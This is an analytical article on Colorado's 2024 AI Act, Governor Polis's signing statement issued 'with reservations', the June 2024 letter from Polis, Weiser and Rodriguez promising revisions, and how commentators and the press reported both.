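# Governor Polis's May 2024 signing statement on Colorado's AI Act and the June 2024 follow-up letter

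## The bill that reached the governor in May 2024

On 17 May 2024 Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, signed Senate Bill 24-205, a law on artificial intelligence in decisions such as hiring and lending, and told legislators in a letter that he did so "with reservations". On 13 June Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, published a second letter promising to revise the law before it took effect. People still quote the letters because the officials responsible for the law conceded its faults in them. The Colorado Sun (2025) cited the first a year later when lawmakers failed to amend the law, and an opinion piece in Complete Colorado (2025) used the second to argue against it. Polis signed a replacement in May 2026, as CBS News reported in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

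### What the law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), often called the Colorado AI Act, defines a developer as a business that makes an AI system, or deliberately changes one in a way that creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, and a deployer as a business that uses a high-risk system. If a Denver consumer-finance company with 200 employees buys software that scores loan applicants, the software's maker is the developer, the lender is the deployer, and every applicant who lives in Colorado is a "consumer" whom the law protects.

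A system is high-risk if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one. Such a decision has a material effect on whether, or on what terms, a person gets education, work, a loan or other financial service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal help. An AI output is a substantial factor if it helps to make the decision and could change the outcome. A lender using an AI score would therefore still be covered if a loan officer made the final decision, as long as the officer relied on the score. The high-risk class excludes systems meant for a "narrow procedural task". It also excludes a list of everyday tools, including calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters, unless they make or are a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

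Both companies owed applicants "reasonable care" against known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, resulting from the use of an AI system, that disfavors people on grounds such as race, age, sex, disability or limited English. It excluded a company's testing of its own system for bias, and efforts to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The Complete Colorado piece attacked this second exclusion as a double standard. Reasonable care did not require a company to guarantee fair results. A company that carried out the steps listed in the act, and any that the attorney general added by rule, was presumed to have used reasonable care, but the attorney general could rebut that presumption with evidence.

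The software maker mostly had to disclose information. It had to give the lender summaries of the training data and tell it the system's limits and foreseeable risks of discrimination, how the maker had tested for them, and how a person should monitor the system in use. It also had to post a summary of its high-risk products on its website. If it learned that the software had caused or probably caused discrimination, it had ninety days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of. It could withhold trade secrets.

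The lender had to have a risk-management program that was reasonable in light of a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also had to complete an impact assessment of the scoring software at least once a year and within ninety days of any substantial modification. The assessment had to cover the software's purpose, input data, scores and performance, the risk of discrimination and what the lender had done about it, and how the lender monitored the software after launch.

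The bill required a lender to tell loan applicants in advance if an AI system would make the decision or be a substantial factor in it, and to describe the system in plain language. If the lender refused the loan, it had to tell the applicant the main reasons, how much the software had contributed, and the type and source of the data. The applicant could correct wrong personal data and appeal, with a human reviewer if technically feasible. If a lender discovered that its software had discriminated, it had to report this to the attorney general within ninety days.

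The bill set lighter requirements for some other lenders. It treated a bank or credit union as compliant if its regulator already examined it under AI rules at least as strict as Colorado's, though the lender had to prove that it qualified. A lender with fewer than fifty full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement if it did not train the software on its own data, used it only in ways the developer had disclosed, and passed on to consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied. It still had to use reasonable care, give applicants the notices and let them appeal.

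Only the attorney general could enforce the act, by treating a violation as a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law. Applicants could not sue under the act, but they could still bring claims under existing laws, such as older anti-discrimination laws. A company had a defense if it found and cured a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework. The attorney general could write detailed rules but did not have to. The act became law on the day Polis signed it, but the duties on developers and deployers were to start on 1 February 2026. Legislators later postponed that date, then replaced the law.

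### Four weeks in the legislature

Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, introduced the bill on 10 April 2024. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records a first Senate vote of 23-11 on 3 May. The House amended the bill and passed it 41-22 on 8 May, the last day of the session, and the Senate accepted the changes and repassed it 28-7 the same day. According to LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024), 39 Democrats and two Republicans voted for the bill in the House, while six Democrats and 16 Republicans voted against it. In the Senate's final vote, one Democrat, Dylan Roberts, and six Republicans voted against it.

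Rodriguez wrote the bill alongside James Maroney, a state senator in Connecticut, so that the two states would pass matching laws that others could copy. According to TSS Colorado, a business-news site, he usually changed his text whenever Maroney changed the Connecticut one. Connecticut's bill, SB 2, passed that state's Senate but died in its House, as the privacy group EPIC recounted in *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024), after Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto. MultiState's *Colorado Governor Receives Landmark AI Bill* (2024) puts the threat on Tuesday 7 May, one day before Colorado's final votes. Rodriguez went ahead without a partner rather than drop the bill.

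Earlier drafts covered general-purpose systems like those behind ChatGPT, and AI that generates images, but the final bill concentrated on high-risk decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024) lists seventeen witnesses at the House committee hearing on 4 May. Even after this narrowing, only one supported the bill, while four opposed it, eleven wanted amendments, and one was neutral. The opponents included both the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce and the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation. The committee voted seven to four to advance the bill.

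Two arms of the state's executive branch disagreed at that hearing. Michael McReynolds, of the Governor's Office of Information Technology, argued for a task force to continue studying the subject because the technology was changing so fast. The neutral witness came from the attorney general's office, which feared that the bill had too few guardrails, according to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024). The Polis administration and others continued to call for turning the bill into a task force, but Rodriguez refused.

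The administration still got a task force, but in addition to the law rather than instead of it. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that a separate measure, House Bill 24-1468, enlarged the legislature's Artificial Intelligence Impact task force from 15 members to 17 and widened its remit to AI and technology bias. The panel now had to include an expert in generative AI and an advocate for people who had suffered discrimination by AI or facial recognition. Polis's spokesperson, Shelby Wieman, said the governor appreciated the bill. *Colorado awaits fate of AI regulation bill*, a report by IAPP, the privacy profession's trade association, said the task force would review SB 24-205 and propose changes before it took effect.

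### The case for a veto and the case for signing

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the national business lobby, wrote to Polis on 7 May, before the bill had passed, to ask for a veto. It argued mainly that existing laws already cover much of what AI systems do, and that legislators could not know which gap the bill filled because they had made no comprehensive study of what those laws miss. The Chamber also predicted that small firms would give up AI tools when faced with compliance costs, lawsuits and a patchwork of differing state laws. Its figures show that nearly a quarter of small businesses used AI and that 39 percent expected to within a year, but not how many would stop because of this bill. The signed act also weakened the prediction somewhat, since it bars private lawsuits and spares many small deployers most of the paperwork. The patchwork argument, however, had grown stronger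 once Connecticut's bill failed.

The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies in the state, sent Polis its own letter on 16 May, the day before he signed. The Sun's account of the letter mentions no request for a veto, but the association made much of the case for one. It called the process "rushed", fairly, since the bill passed four weeks after it was introduced. It also objected that the definition of AI could cover all software. The definition is loose, covering any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, but most of the act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, so the breadth mattered less than the association implied.

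The association's complaint about appeals was better founded. It argued that applicants cannot tell whether a refusal came from discrimination, and so could appeal any refusal "simply because it was adverse". Under the act, an adverse decision involving a high-risk system does give the applicant a right to appeal, with no need to allege bias. The Denver lender would have had to offer an appeal to nearly everyone it turned down based on a score. The act made an exception only where an appeal was not in the consumer's best interest, for instance because delay might endanger someone's life.

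Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that the Consumer Technology Association urged Polis to reject the bill. Smaller companies worried about being held liable for what customers did with their products. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs the Denver start-up Thumper.ai, told Colorado Newsline that a customer might misuse a general-purpose tool to screen loan applications and then blame the company that supplied it (*Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, 2024).

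Rodriguez replied that waiting had drawbacks too, telling colleagues in April, "Every year we wait it gets harder to unravel." Sheila Traister, a member of the screen actors' union who testified against the bill, argued instead that a law written before anyone fully understands its subject is "much harder to unwind". Brianna Titone, one of the bill's two House sponsors, acknowledged that a first law of its kind would be imperfect and counted on the attorney general's rulemaking to catch up with the technology before 2026. She also said Washington had begun to study Colorado's right-to-repair laws as a model.

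Consumer groups wanted a stronger law but preferred this one to none. After the signing, Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports said that people were "totally in the dark" about the software that helps decide who gets an apartment, an insurance policy or a job interview. Her group wanted several loopholes closed. The act doesn't define "narrow procedural task", so a company might claim that screening out résumés is one, and the trade-secret clause lets companies decide what to withhold. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties nonprofit, thought the enforcement provisions very weak and the small-business exemption far too broad, but told the Sun that the bill was "as good as I could hope for". Both consumer groups and industry critics were counting on changes to the law before February 2026, though industry wanted it weakened.

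### Sign, veto or wait

Under the section of the Colorado Constitution headed *Bills Presented to Governor* (2020 text), a governor can sign a bill, veto it by returning it with objections, or let it become law without a signature. The governor has ten days to act during a session, or thirty days from adjournment once the session has ended. SB 24-205 reached Polis on 13 May, five days after adjournment, so he had until 7 June.

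A veto would have been final because lawmakers can override one only while they are in session. An override also requires two-thirds of each chamber, or 44 votes in the House and 24 in the Senate, according to the Colorado Senate Republicans' *Understanding the Colorado Veto Process*, which is also the source for the session limit. The bill had received only 41 votes in the House. Polis would also have had to give reasons for a veto. In *Romer v. Colorado General Assembly*, published by Justia, the state's Supreme Court held in 1992 that a governor who had written only "disapproved and vetoed" on bills had not validly vetoed them, because a governor must tell legislators and the public why he or she disapproves.

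Signing carries no such requirement, and a letter sent with a signature is not part of the constitutional procedure. Polis's letter could not strike out a clause, suspend the appeal right or postpone the start date. The lender's duties would have been the same if he had signed without a letter or let the bill become law without his signature.

It is less clear whether a Colorado court might use such a letter to interpret the law. The provision reproduced in FindLaw's *Ambiguous statutes* (2025) lets judges interpreting an ambiguous statute consider the statute's purpose, the circumstances of its passage, its legislative history and several other things, "among other matters". That phrase leaves room for a governor's letter. But Pelegrin (2016), writing on the blog of the legislature's legal office, describes Colorado's legislative history as the versions of a bill, the amendments, the testimony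 and the debates, and doesn't mention anything the governor writes afterwards. In California, an appeals court in 2008 counted a signing message by Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger as legislative history, according to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*. Even there, a signing message helps only where the text is unclear, and the date of 1 February 2026 was clear.

The remaining use of a signing statement is political. A governor can tell legislators which changes he would welcome and put his doubts on record in case the law goes badly. Polis had said little about his position while the bill was moving. After the final votes, Wieman said only that Polis would review the text carefully, and the Sun reported speculation at the Capitol that he might veto it. But Polis had also told reporters that month that he was comfortable with the bill, because its late start left "ample time for any improvements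 that need to be made". The law was to start twenty and a half months after he signed it, with one full regular session of the legislature in between.

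## What the signing statement of 17 May 2024 says, and how it was reported

Polis signed SB 24-205 on a Friday evening, without a ceremony. The governor's news release that day, reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Colo. Gov. Polis Takes Action on Bills* (2024), lists nine bills he signed "administratively". SB 24-205 is the only one with a link to a signing statement. He vetoed six other bills the same day and explained each veto in a letter.

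### What Polis told legislators

Polis hoped that signing the bill would further the conversation about AI, "especially at the national level". In a passage that The Hill quoted, he credited the sponsors for their interest in preventing discrimination and protecting consumers "as Colorado leads in this space". In the same sentence he urged them to "significantly improve on this before it takes effect". He added that he would work to keep Colorado a home for new technology and give its residents full access to AI products.

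Polis gave his reasons for signing in half of one sentence, writing that the "guardrails, long timeline for implementation and limitations contained in the final version" were "adequate for me to sign this legislation today". He had already pointed to the late start when reporters asked him about the bill earlier in the month. In the second half of the sentence, he said he was "concerned about the impact this law may have" on an industry producing important technology for the state's consumers and businesses. The passages reporters quoted contain no estimate of the jobs or investment at stake.

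In the longest published extract, in Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law*, Polis warned that a patchwork of differing state laws can hold back innovation and discourage competition. Employers already faced differing rules on hiring software. Workforce Bulletin, a law firm's blog, pointed out that New York City had since July 2023 enforced a law requiring notice to job applicants and yearly bias audits of such software. A company recruiting in both New York and Denver would have had to satisfy two sets of rules. *Colorado’s Landmark AI Legislation Would Create Significant Compliance Burden for Employers*, by the employment lawyers Ray, Argento and colleagues, noted that the Colorado act let a company reuse an impact assessment written for another law if the two were reasonably similar. This eased the burden a little, but the company would still have had to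 run Colorado's notices and appeals separately.

Polis wrote that protecting consumers from discrimination by AI "is better considered and applied by the federal government", which could "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens on innovators". Federal preemption displaces state law on the same subject, so he was asking Congress to override the law he had just signed. He also wanted a level playing field between states and access to "life-saving and money-saving AI technologies".

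Congress had no such law ready. Two days earlier, a bipartisan Senate group led by Chuck Schumer had published a 31-page roadmap for AI policy. The law firm Seyfarth Shaw wrote in *Colorado Governor Signs Broad AI Bill Regulating Employment Decisions* (2024) that the roadmap contained no specific proposals on employment and that a comprehensive federal law on the subject was unlikely in the near term.

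Polis told legislators that if Congress failed to provide "a needed cohesive federal approach", they should pass another bill to make SB 24-205 "conform with evidence based findings and recommendations". In the meantime, he wanted industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" and to consider in their discussions the effect of "creating a separate anti-discrimination framework for AI systems only". *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High Risk AI*, a summary by the law firm Manatt, connects his hopes for further work on the law with the legislature's AI task force.

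These requests range widely, from fine-tuning the law, to improving it significantly, to asking whether AI needs its own discrimination rules, which would put the whole act in question. In the published extracts, Polis singled out only one feature of the law for legislators to reexamine, its treatment of intent.

### Whether discrimination laws require intent

Polis wrote that laws against discrimination "generally focus on prohibiting intentional discriminatory conduct". He said SB 24-205 departed from that practice by regulating "the results of AI system use, regardless of intent".

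This leaves out much of employment and housing law, two of the fields the act covered. Federal law has long allowed plaintiffs to show discrimination from unequal results for a protected group, without proving intent. This is known as disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma or passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements disqualified Black applicants at a much higher rate, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. Congress wrote the disparate-impact rule into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court held that the Fair Housing Act also allows such claims.

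To win these cases, the plaintiff has to show that a particular practice caused the unequal numbers, not just that the numbers are unequal. An employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary to the business, and the plaintiff can answer that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative.

Colorado had also passed a law of this kind before, though only for insurance. SB 21-169, which Polis signed in 2021, bars insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate. It defines unfair discrimination by disproportionately negative outcomes for a protected group that go beyond what the insurance risk justifies, whether or not the insurer intended them.

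The word "generally" makes his claim easier to defend, since much discrimination law does concern intent, and the federal Constitution's guarantee of equal protection requires proof of it. Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank, defended Polis on this point, arguing that plaintiffs in most Colorado discrimination cases must prove intentional conduct, whereas SB 24-205 required only statistical patterns of inequity. Even if most cases do require proof of intent, that does not show that impact claims were new to the law.

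The second half misdescribes the act. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact", and a court could read "unlawful" as limiting the term to disparities that other laws already forbid. Legislators had also narrowed the definition. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024) covered any system that "materially increases the risk" of such treatment or impact, while the final act covered only use that "results in" it.

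The act also did not make a company liable for every unequal result. If the Denver lender's software approved fewer women than men, the gap alone would not have put the lender in breach of its duty of care. The lender would have been in breach only if it had failed to take reasonable care, and it would have been presumed to have taken such care if it had followed the listed steps. Polis was right that intent did not matter, but he did not mention the reasonable care standard. Ray and colleagues summarized his objection as one to a "negligence standard". He does not use that term in the published extracts, but it describes the act better than his own phrase does.

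Two commentators praised Polis's objection that the law regulated results, then argued for something close to the opposite. *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the objection astute, then argued that regulators should focus on "actual algorithmic outputs and outcomes" rather than on the underlying models. In *Gov. Jared Polis loves AI to death* (2025), Jon Caldara, who heads the Independence Institute, a Denver think tank, agreed with the objection but complained a paragraph later that the law "doesn’t target outcomes".

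Their real complaint seems to be that the act imposed duties before anyone had been harmed. Logan Cerkovnik of Thumper.ai put this more clearly when he asked Colorado Newsline whether the law was moving from actual discrimination "to the risk of discrimination before it happens". It was, because a lender had to assess its software every year even if the software had never treated anyone unfairly. Whether this is a fault depends on how easily applicants could detect unfair treatment afterwards, and consumer groups had argued that they mostly could not.

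### Whether the law covered "all developers and deployers"

Polis also described the law as "a complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI" in the state, with only narrow exceptions for small companies that use AI. Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill* quotes the full sentence. "Complex" is a fair description, since the act required assessments, notices, reports and appeals.

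The word "all" is too broad. The act's main requirements applied to developers and deployers of high-risk systems, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. For other AI systems that deal with consumers, such as a bicycle shop's chatbot that recommends frame sizes, a company only had to disclose that the system was AI, unless that would be obvious. The act's definitions may have contributed to the overstatement. They count only users of high-risk systems as deployers, so "all deployers" is correct in the statutory sense, but they count the maker of any AI system as a developer, so "all developers" is too broad.

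The boundary was less clear for general-purpose models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, argued in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that its chatbot Grok was high-risk because customers could rely on it in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. xAI had an interest in arguing this, since it had to show that the law applied to it in order to sue. If a court had accepted the argument, though, Polis's "all" would have been more accurate for the makers of large models.

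Polis described the small-business exception more accurately than some of his supporters did. The exception covered only small deployers that met certain conditions, so a three-person start-up selling résumé-screening software would have had the same duties as a large vendor. Reason Foundation wrote that the act exempted both developers and deployers with fewer than fifty employees from its reporting requirements.

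### The press coverage and the quotations

Most news outlets led with the new law and mentioned the letter afterward. Colorado Newsline opened by reporting that Colorado was the first state to create a regulatory framework for AI, and mentioned the governor's reservations in its third paragraph. Pluribus News began with "the nation’s most sweeping" AI bill, and The Hill described a "first-in-the-nation law" before turning to the governor's doubts. Bloomberg Government's headline included both the sweeping bill and the call for changes. The Colorado Sun mentioned the letter in its second sentence, and TSS Colorado began its headline with the words "With reservations".

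Most readers of these reports would have learned that Polis had doubts, but many would have missed why he signed anyway. The Sun, Denver7, TSS Colorado, Pluribus News and MultiState all started quoting halfway through the sentence, at "I am concerned", omitting the words "adequate for me to sign". Colorado Newsline printed both halves, as did the R Street Institute, even though it was arguing against the law.

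Denver7 also reported that Polis had put consumer protection above all other concerns, but the long extract it published does not support this. In it, he called protecting consumers important and then said that the federal government should do it. The station also described high-risk systems as ones that typically manage traffic and utilities, but the act was not about those systems.

Sources quote one sentence of the letter differently. Denver7, TSS Colorado, Pluribus News and Seyfarth quote Polis as warning that a patchwork can "tamper innovation and deter competition in an open market". MultiState has "temper innovation". xAI's 2026 complaint has "hamper innovation", as does a report on the lawsuit by PYMNTS, a payments-news site. The Sun has "tamper", but "defer competition" instead of "deter competition". It also quotes Polis on "the burgeoning artificial industry", where The Hill and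 Seyfarth have "artificial intelligence industry".

"Tamper innovation" is not good English, which suggests that the governor's office wrote it. Several newsrooms are unlikely to have made the same odd mistake separately, while an editor could easily have corrected it to "temper" or "hamper". Polis may well have meant "hamper", since he used that word elsewhere in the letter. However, xAI's footnote cites the same PDF that the governor's release links to, so its lawyers may have taken their wording from the original. Checking that PDF, rather than counting quotations, would settle the matter. The difference in meaning is small, although "temper" is milder than the others and to "defer" competition is only to delay it.

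A rewording by Richards (2024), a policy director at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, changed the meaning more. Richards quotes Polis as saying that state regulation "could stifle innovation", but omits the words "in a patchwork". This makes Polis's complaint about differing state laws read as an objection to any state regulation. Richards also wrote that Polis made the remarks at a signing ceremony, although the governor's office had listed the bill among those signed without one.

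### The "veto" reading and the industry groups' reply

Richards thought the statement "sounded more like a veto", and the R Street Institute wrote that it "read more like it could have been a veto notice". Caldara made the same comparison a year later. In *The Lurking Dangers in State-Level AI Regulation*, published by the conservative think tank the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2024) regretted that Polis had not vetoed the bill and wrote that governors rarely denounce a bill while signing it. All four opposed the law, so they had a reason to play up the governor's doubts.

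Polis objected to more than the act's drafting. He disputed one of its central ideas, that intent should not matter, and he doubted that a state should regulate AI at all, an objection Colorado's legislators could not have met with any amendment.

But Polis also called the final version adequate, thanked the sponsors and asked legislators to amend the law rather than repeal it. He vetoed six other bills that day, which shows that he was willing to veto bills he wanted stopped and undercuts Caldara's explanation that he "can't veto much of anything". The statement makes more sense as conditional approval from a governor who expected legislators to amend the law before its duties began, more than twenty months later.

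Polis wanted the federal government to protect consumers under one set of rules, not to leave AI unregulated. The R Street Institute compared his position to the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s, and Caldara linked it to a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. But the passage they both quoted is only about who should protect people from discrimination.

Workday, which sells human-resources software, took a milder view of the letter than the think tanks did. In an email to the Sun, its head of public policy, Chandler Morse, congratulated Polis on the bill, agreed with him that there was "room for improvement", and said he hoped other states would follow Colorado's approach.

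Sixteen industry groups, including the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Colorado Hospital Association, wrote to Polis on 24 May, a week after the signing. In AFSA's *SB24-205 Industry Letter to Gov. Jared Polis* (2024), they thanked him for the concerns in his signing statement and borrowed his language, asking to work on amendments "to significantly improve SB24-205". They wanted a place in the task force's discussions and did not ask for repeal. They also complained that they had often had to watch Connecticut's amendments to learn what would change in Colorado's bill a week or two later.

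The groups disagreed with Polis on one point, the long timeline, which he had counted among his reasons for signing. They told him that a delayed start would not reduce the risk to Colorado businesses if the law's text stayed the same. They argued that companies deciding where to invest would take the law into account before 2026, and that the attorney general's broad power to write rules made it harder for companies to know what they would have to comply with.

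## The June 2024 letter from Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, and how it was reported

After Polis signed SB 24-205, about 200 technology executives and investors wrote to him to express their "collective concern" about it, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law*. Talks about changing the law began in early June, after state officials had heard these complaints, according to The Colorado Sun. On 13 June, less than four weeks after the signing, Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez published a letter promising "a process to revise the new law" before its duties began.

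### What the executives objected to

The signers included Bryan Leach, chief executive of the shopping-app company Ibotta, and Kent Thiry, who used to run the dialysis company DaVita. Brad Feld and David Cohen, who founded the start-up investor Techstars with Polis, also signed.

Dan Caruso, another signer, founded the telecoms company Zayo and heads an investment firm. He told the Sun that he learned of the bill only after it became law, when confused investors and technology companies contacted him. He gave the example of a grocery store whose checkout uses AI to scan and total purchases. He thought the law could impose new reporting requirements on the store even if it had nothing to do with the AI inside.

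The checkout almost certainly would not have counted as a high-risk system, because adding up a bill does not decide anyone's access to a job, a loan, housing or anything else on the act's list of consequential decisions. For the checkout, the store would not have had to complete an impact assessment or report to the attorney general. At most, it might have had to tell shoppers that they were dealing with AI, if that was not obvious.

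The same store would have had far more duties if it had bought software to screen applicants for cashier jobs. With fifty or more employees, it would have needed a risk management program and a yearly assessment of the software. Caruso was right that the law put duties on companies that merely buy AI, but his example was a poor one.

The Sun also mentioned confusion over whether a local company using ChatGPT would have to reassess its compliance when OpenAI changed the product. Under the act, an update required a new impact assessment only if the company used ChatGPT in consequential decisions and OpenAI had deliberately made a change that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. The company then had ninety days to complete the assessment. Companies that qualified for the small-business exception did not have to complete one. In practice, the company would have depended on OpenAI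 to tell it which kind of update it had received.

Caruso also feared that the law would drive investment and technology jobs out of Colorado. The three officials repeated this fear in their letter, attributing it to "many of our home grown businesses," but gave no figures. The law's duties would not take effect for more than nineteen months, so any damage by June would have come from investors' expectations rather than compliance costs.

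A month before the letter, on 16 May, Axios' *Colorado attorney general backs AI bill that governor may veto* (2024) reported that Weiser supported the bill, and his office had told legislators that it had too few guardrails. Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025) reported that he told a conference in August 2025 that nobody had brought him into the discussions while the bill was moving and that he first talked about it with the technology community after Polis signed it. These remarks are hard to reconcile with his office's testimony at the House hearing, but if he first spoke with the industry after the signing, that would help explain why his position changed so quickly.

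### The five proposed changes

The officials listed five areas for improvement, which they said they would work on "as we begin the process of Colorado's new AI law". A word, presumably "revising", is missing before "Colorado's".

They first proposed refining the definition of AI systems "to the most high-risk systems". This wording conflates two definitions in the act, a very broad one of an AI system and a narrower one of a high-risk system. A tighter definition of an AI system might have removed some ordinary software from the law. A tighter definition of a high-risk system might have exempted the Denver lender if a loan officer, rather than the scoring software, mainly determined its lending decisions. In a speech that September, *Developing a True North for Regulating AI*, Weiser (2024) summarized the proposal as a change to the high-risk definition, but he also warned that a careless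 definition of AI could end up regulating software in general.

The new definition was meant to match federal measures and the laws of states with large technology sectors. Congress had passed no comparable law, and California, the obvious state to match, was considering AB 2930, a bill much like Colorado's. Covington & Burling's *Colorado and California Continue to Refine AI Legislation as Legislative Sessions Wane* (2024) reports that the California Assembly passed the bill on 21 May. It would have required impact assessments and notices from deployers as well as developers. If it had become law, following California would have made it harder to ease the requirements on deployers in Colorado.

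The officials next proposed focusing regulation on developers of high-risk systems rather than on "smaller companies" that use AI inside software bought from someone else. The act already exempted many deployers with fewer than fifty employees from most of the paperwork. The officials did not say how much larger a company could be and still count as small, so the Denver lender, with 200 employees, could not have told whether they meant to include it. Weiser's September summary was broader, contrasting developers with deployers in general, "including small companies".

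Weiser gave his reasons in the speech and in later testimony. Companies increasingly buy ordinary software with AI built into it, so duties on deployers could reach almost every organization in the state. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he added that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department. He thought the companies that create products for uses where discrimination could arise should do the impact assessments.

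That is a reasonable argument about impact assessments, since the maker of loan-scoring software usually knows more about it than the lender does. It is weaker for the notices, because the maker has no dealings with the applicant and may not know why the lender refused a particular loan. If the lender no longer had to explain the refusal, the maker could not easily explain it instead.

The proposal to move the burden from deployers to developers would also have done little for some of the small firms that had complained. Eli Wood, founder of the software company Black Flag Design, argued while the bill was pending that start-ups like his build on free, open-source AI systems and could be penalized for bias already in them. He wanted the law to target large corporations' models. But under the act, a start-up of any size is itself a developer if it adapts an open-source system in a way that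 creates a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, so it would still have carried the burden.

The officials' third proposal was to replace "a proactive disclosure regime" with the attorney general "investigating matters after the fact". The attorney general could already investigate violations under the act, so the proposal would have changed only what companies had to disclose beforehand. Read broadly, it would have removed the lender's duties to notify applicants in advance, post a statement on its website and report discrimination within ninety days. It might not have covered impact assessments, which companies kept in their own files and gave to the attorney general only on request.

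Developers would have gained from this too. The law firm Covington & Burling concluded that the plan might greatly reduce deployers' disclosures but that officials had shown no willingness to ease the requirements for developers. But most of the act's requirements for developers were disclosures, so removing them would have left a law focused on developers with little beyond the duty of reasonable care.

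Weiser defended investigation after the fact as the more common way to protect people from discrimination. He cited the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which used a law that predates modern AI to act against Citigroup for discriminating against Armenian Americans who applied for credit. Another example in the same speech weakens this defense. Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning system to look for childcare-benefit fraud and wrongly accused as many as 26,000 parents, and the state took more than a thousand children into foster care before the error came to light. In 2023 Weiser had led 23 states in recommending transparency, testing and assessment together with enforcement after the fact, whereas the June letter treated disclosure and later enforcement as alternatives.

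### The appeal to the attorney general

The fourth proposal was to make clear that the consumer's right of appeal "refers to" an appeal to the attorney general about matters that might warrant investigation. The act instead gave consumers an appeal to the deployer, though the proposal's wording suggests that the act already meant the attorney general.

Under the act, an applicant whom the Denver lender had refused because of a software score could ask the lender to look at her application again, without alleging discrimination, and might get the loan. Under the officials' version, she would have complained to the attorney general about suspected discrimination. He might have investigated the lender, but that would not have given her a second decision on the loan. The officials' version would have taken the appeal away from most rejected applicants, which would have met the Colorado Technology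 Association's objection that nearly all of them could appeal.

The officials said consumers could also take discrimination complaints to the Colorado Civil Rights Commission. This gave applicants no new rights, because the act did not change their rights under other laws.

Brianna Titone, one of the House sponsors, described the act similarly that month. In a Colorado Public Radio report that WRVO republished as *In writing the country’s most sweeping AI law, Colorado focused on fairness* (2024), she said that someone fired by an AI process could go to the attorney general's office and ask it to check for bias. People could complain to that office, but that was not the appeal the act provided.

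The last proposal corresponded to no particular provision and committed the officials only to "considering other measures" to make Colorado welcoming to innovation, especially for early-stage companies. One obvious measure was an exemption for small developers, which the act lacked and which might have helped Wood's company. In his 2025 testimony, Weiser suggested exempting start-ups that were no more than five years old, had raised at most $10 million in capital and had at most $5 million in revenue.

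### Other states and the start date

All three officials endorsed the complaint Polis had made in May about a patchwork of state laws. They wanted Colorado's law to show Congress that states were interested in a national framework, and said they did not intend "to create one of 50 distinct regulatory frameworks". Polis had gone further in May and asked for federal rules that would preempt state ones, but the June letter does not mention preemption. Its signers instead offered to keep Colorado's rules consistent with those of other states, which Colorado legislators could do without waiting for Congress.

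For the sake of that consistency, the officials were "open to delays" in carrying out the law. They also wrote that it would not take effect "until 2026 at the earliest", although the statute set the effective date as 1 February 2026. They proposed no later date, and only a new act could set one.

Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez did not promise to repeal the law or publish any draft wording. They wanted to finish the revision well before February 2026, but they could not guarantee that it would pass. Legislators would not meet again until January 2025 unless someone called a special session, which the Sun described as highly unlikely. Until then, companies had to plan for the law as written. In *Updates to Colorado AI Act expected*, a note to clients, the law firm Hogan Lovells took the letter as a sign that Weiser might enforce the act gently at first while he waited for changes. That was a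 guess, since the officials had written nothing about how he would enforce the existing text.

### How it differed from the May statement

Polis alone signed the May statement, which he addressed to the legislature. He, Weiser and Rodriguez addressed the June letter to "innovators, consumers, and all those interested in the AI space". The letter is much more specific than the statement, in which Polis asked industry leaders and others to "fine tune the provisions" but named few of them. Four of the letter's five areas correspond to definitions or duties in the act, so a company's lawyer could work out roughly which ones might change.

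The exception is intent, which none of the five areas mentions. Polis had urged legislators in May to reexamine the law's coverage of discrimination "regardless of intent", but the June plan would have left the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination unchanged. The officials did not explain the omission. Rodriguez may have been unwilling to sign a letter that included it, or the executives may have cared more about paperwork than about the legal standard.

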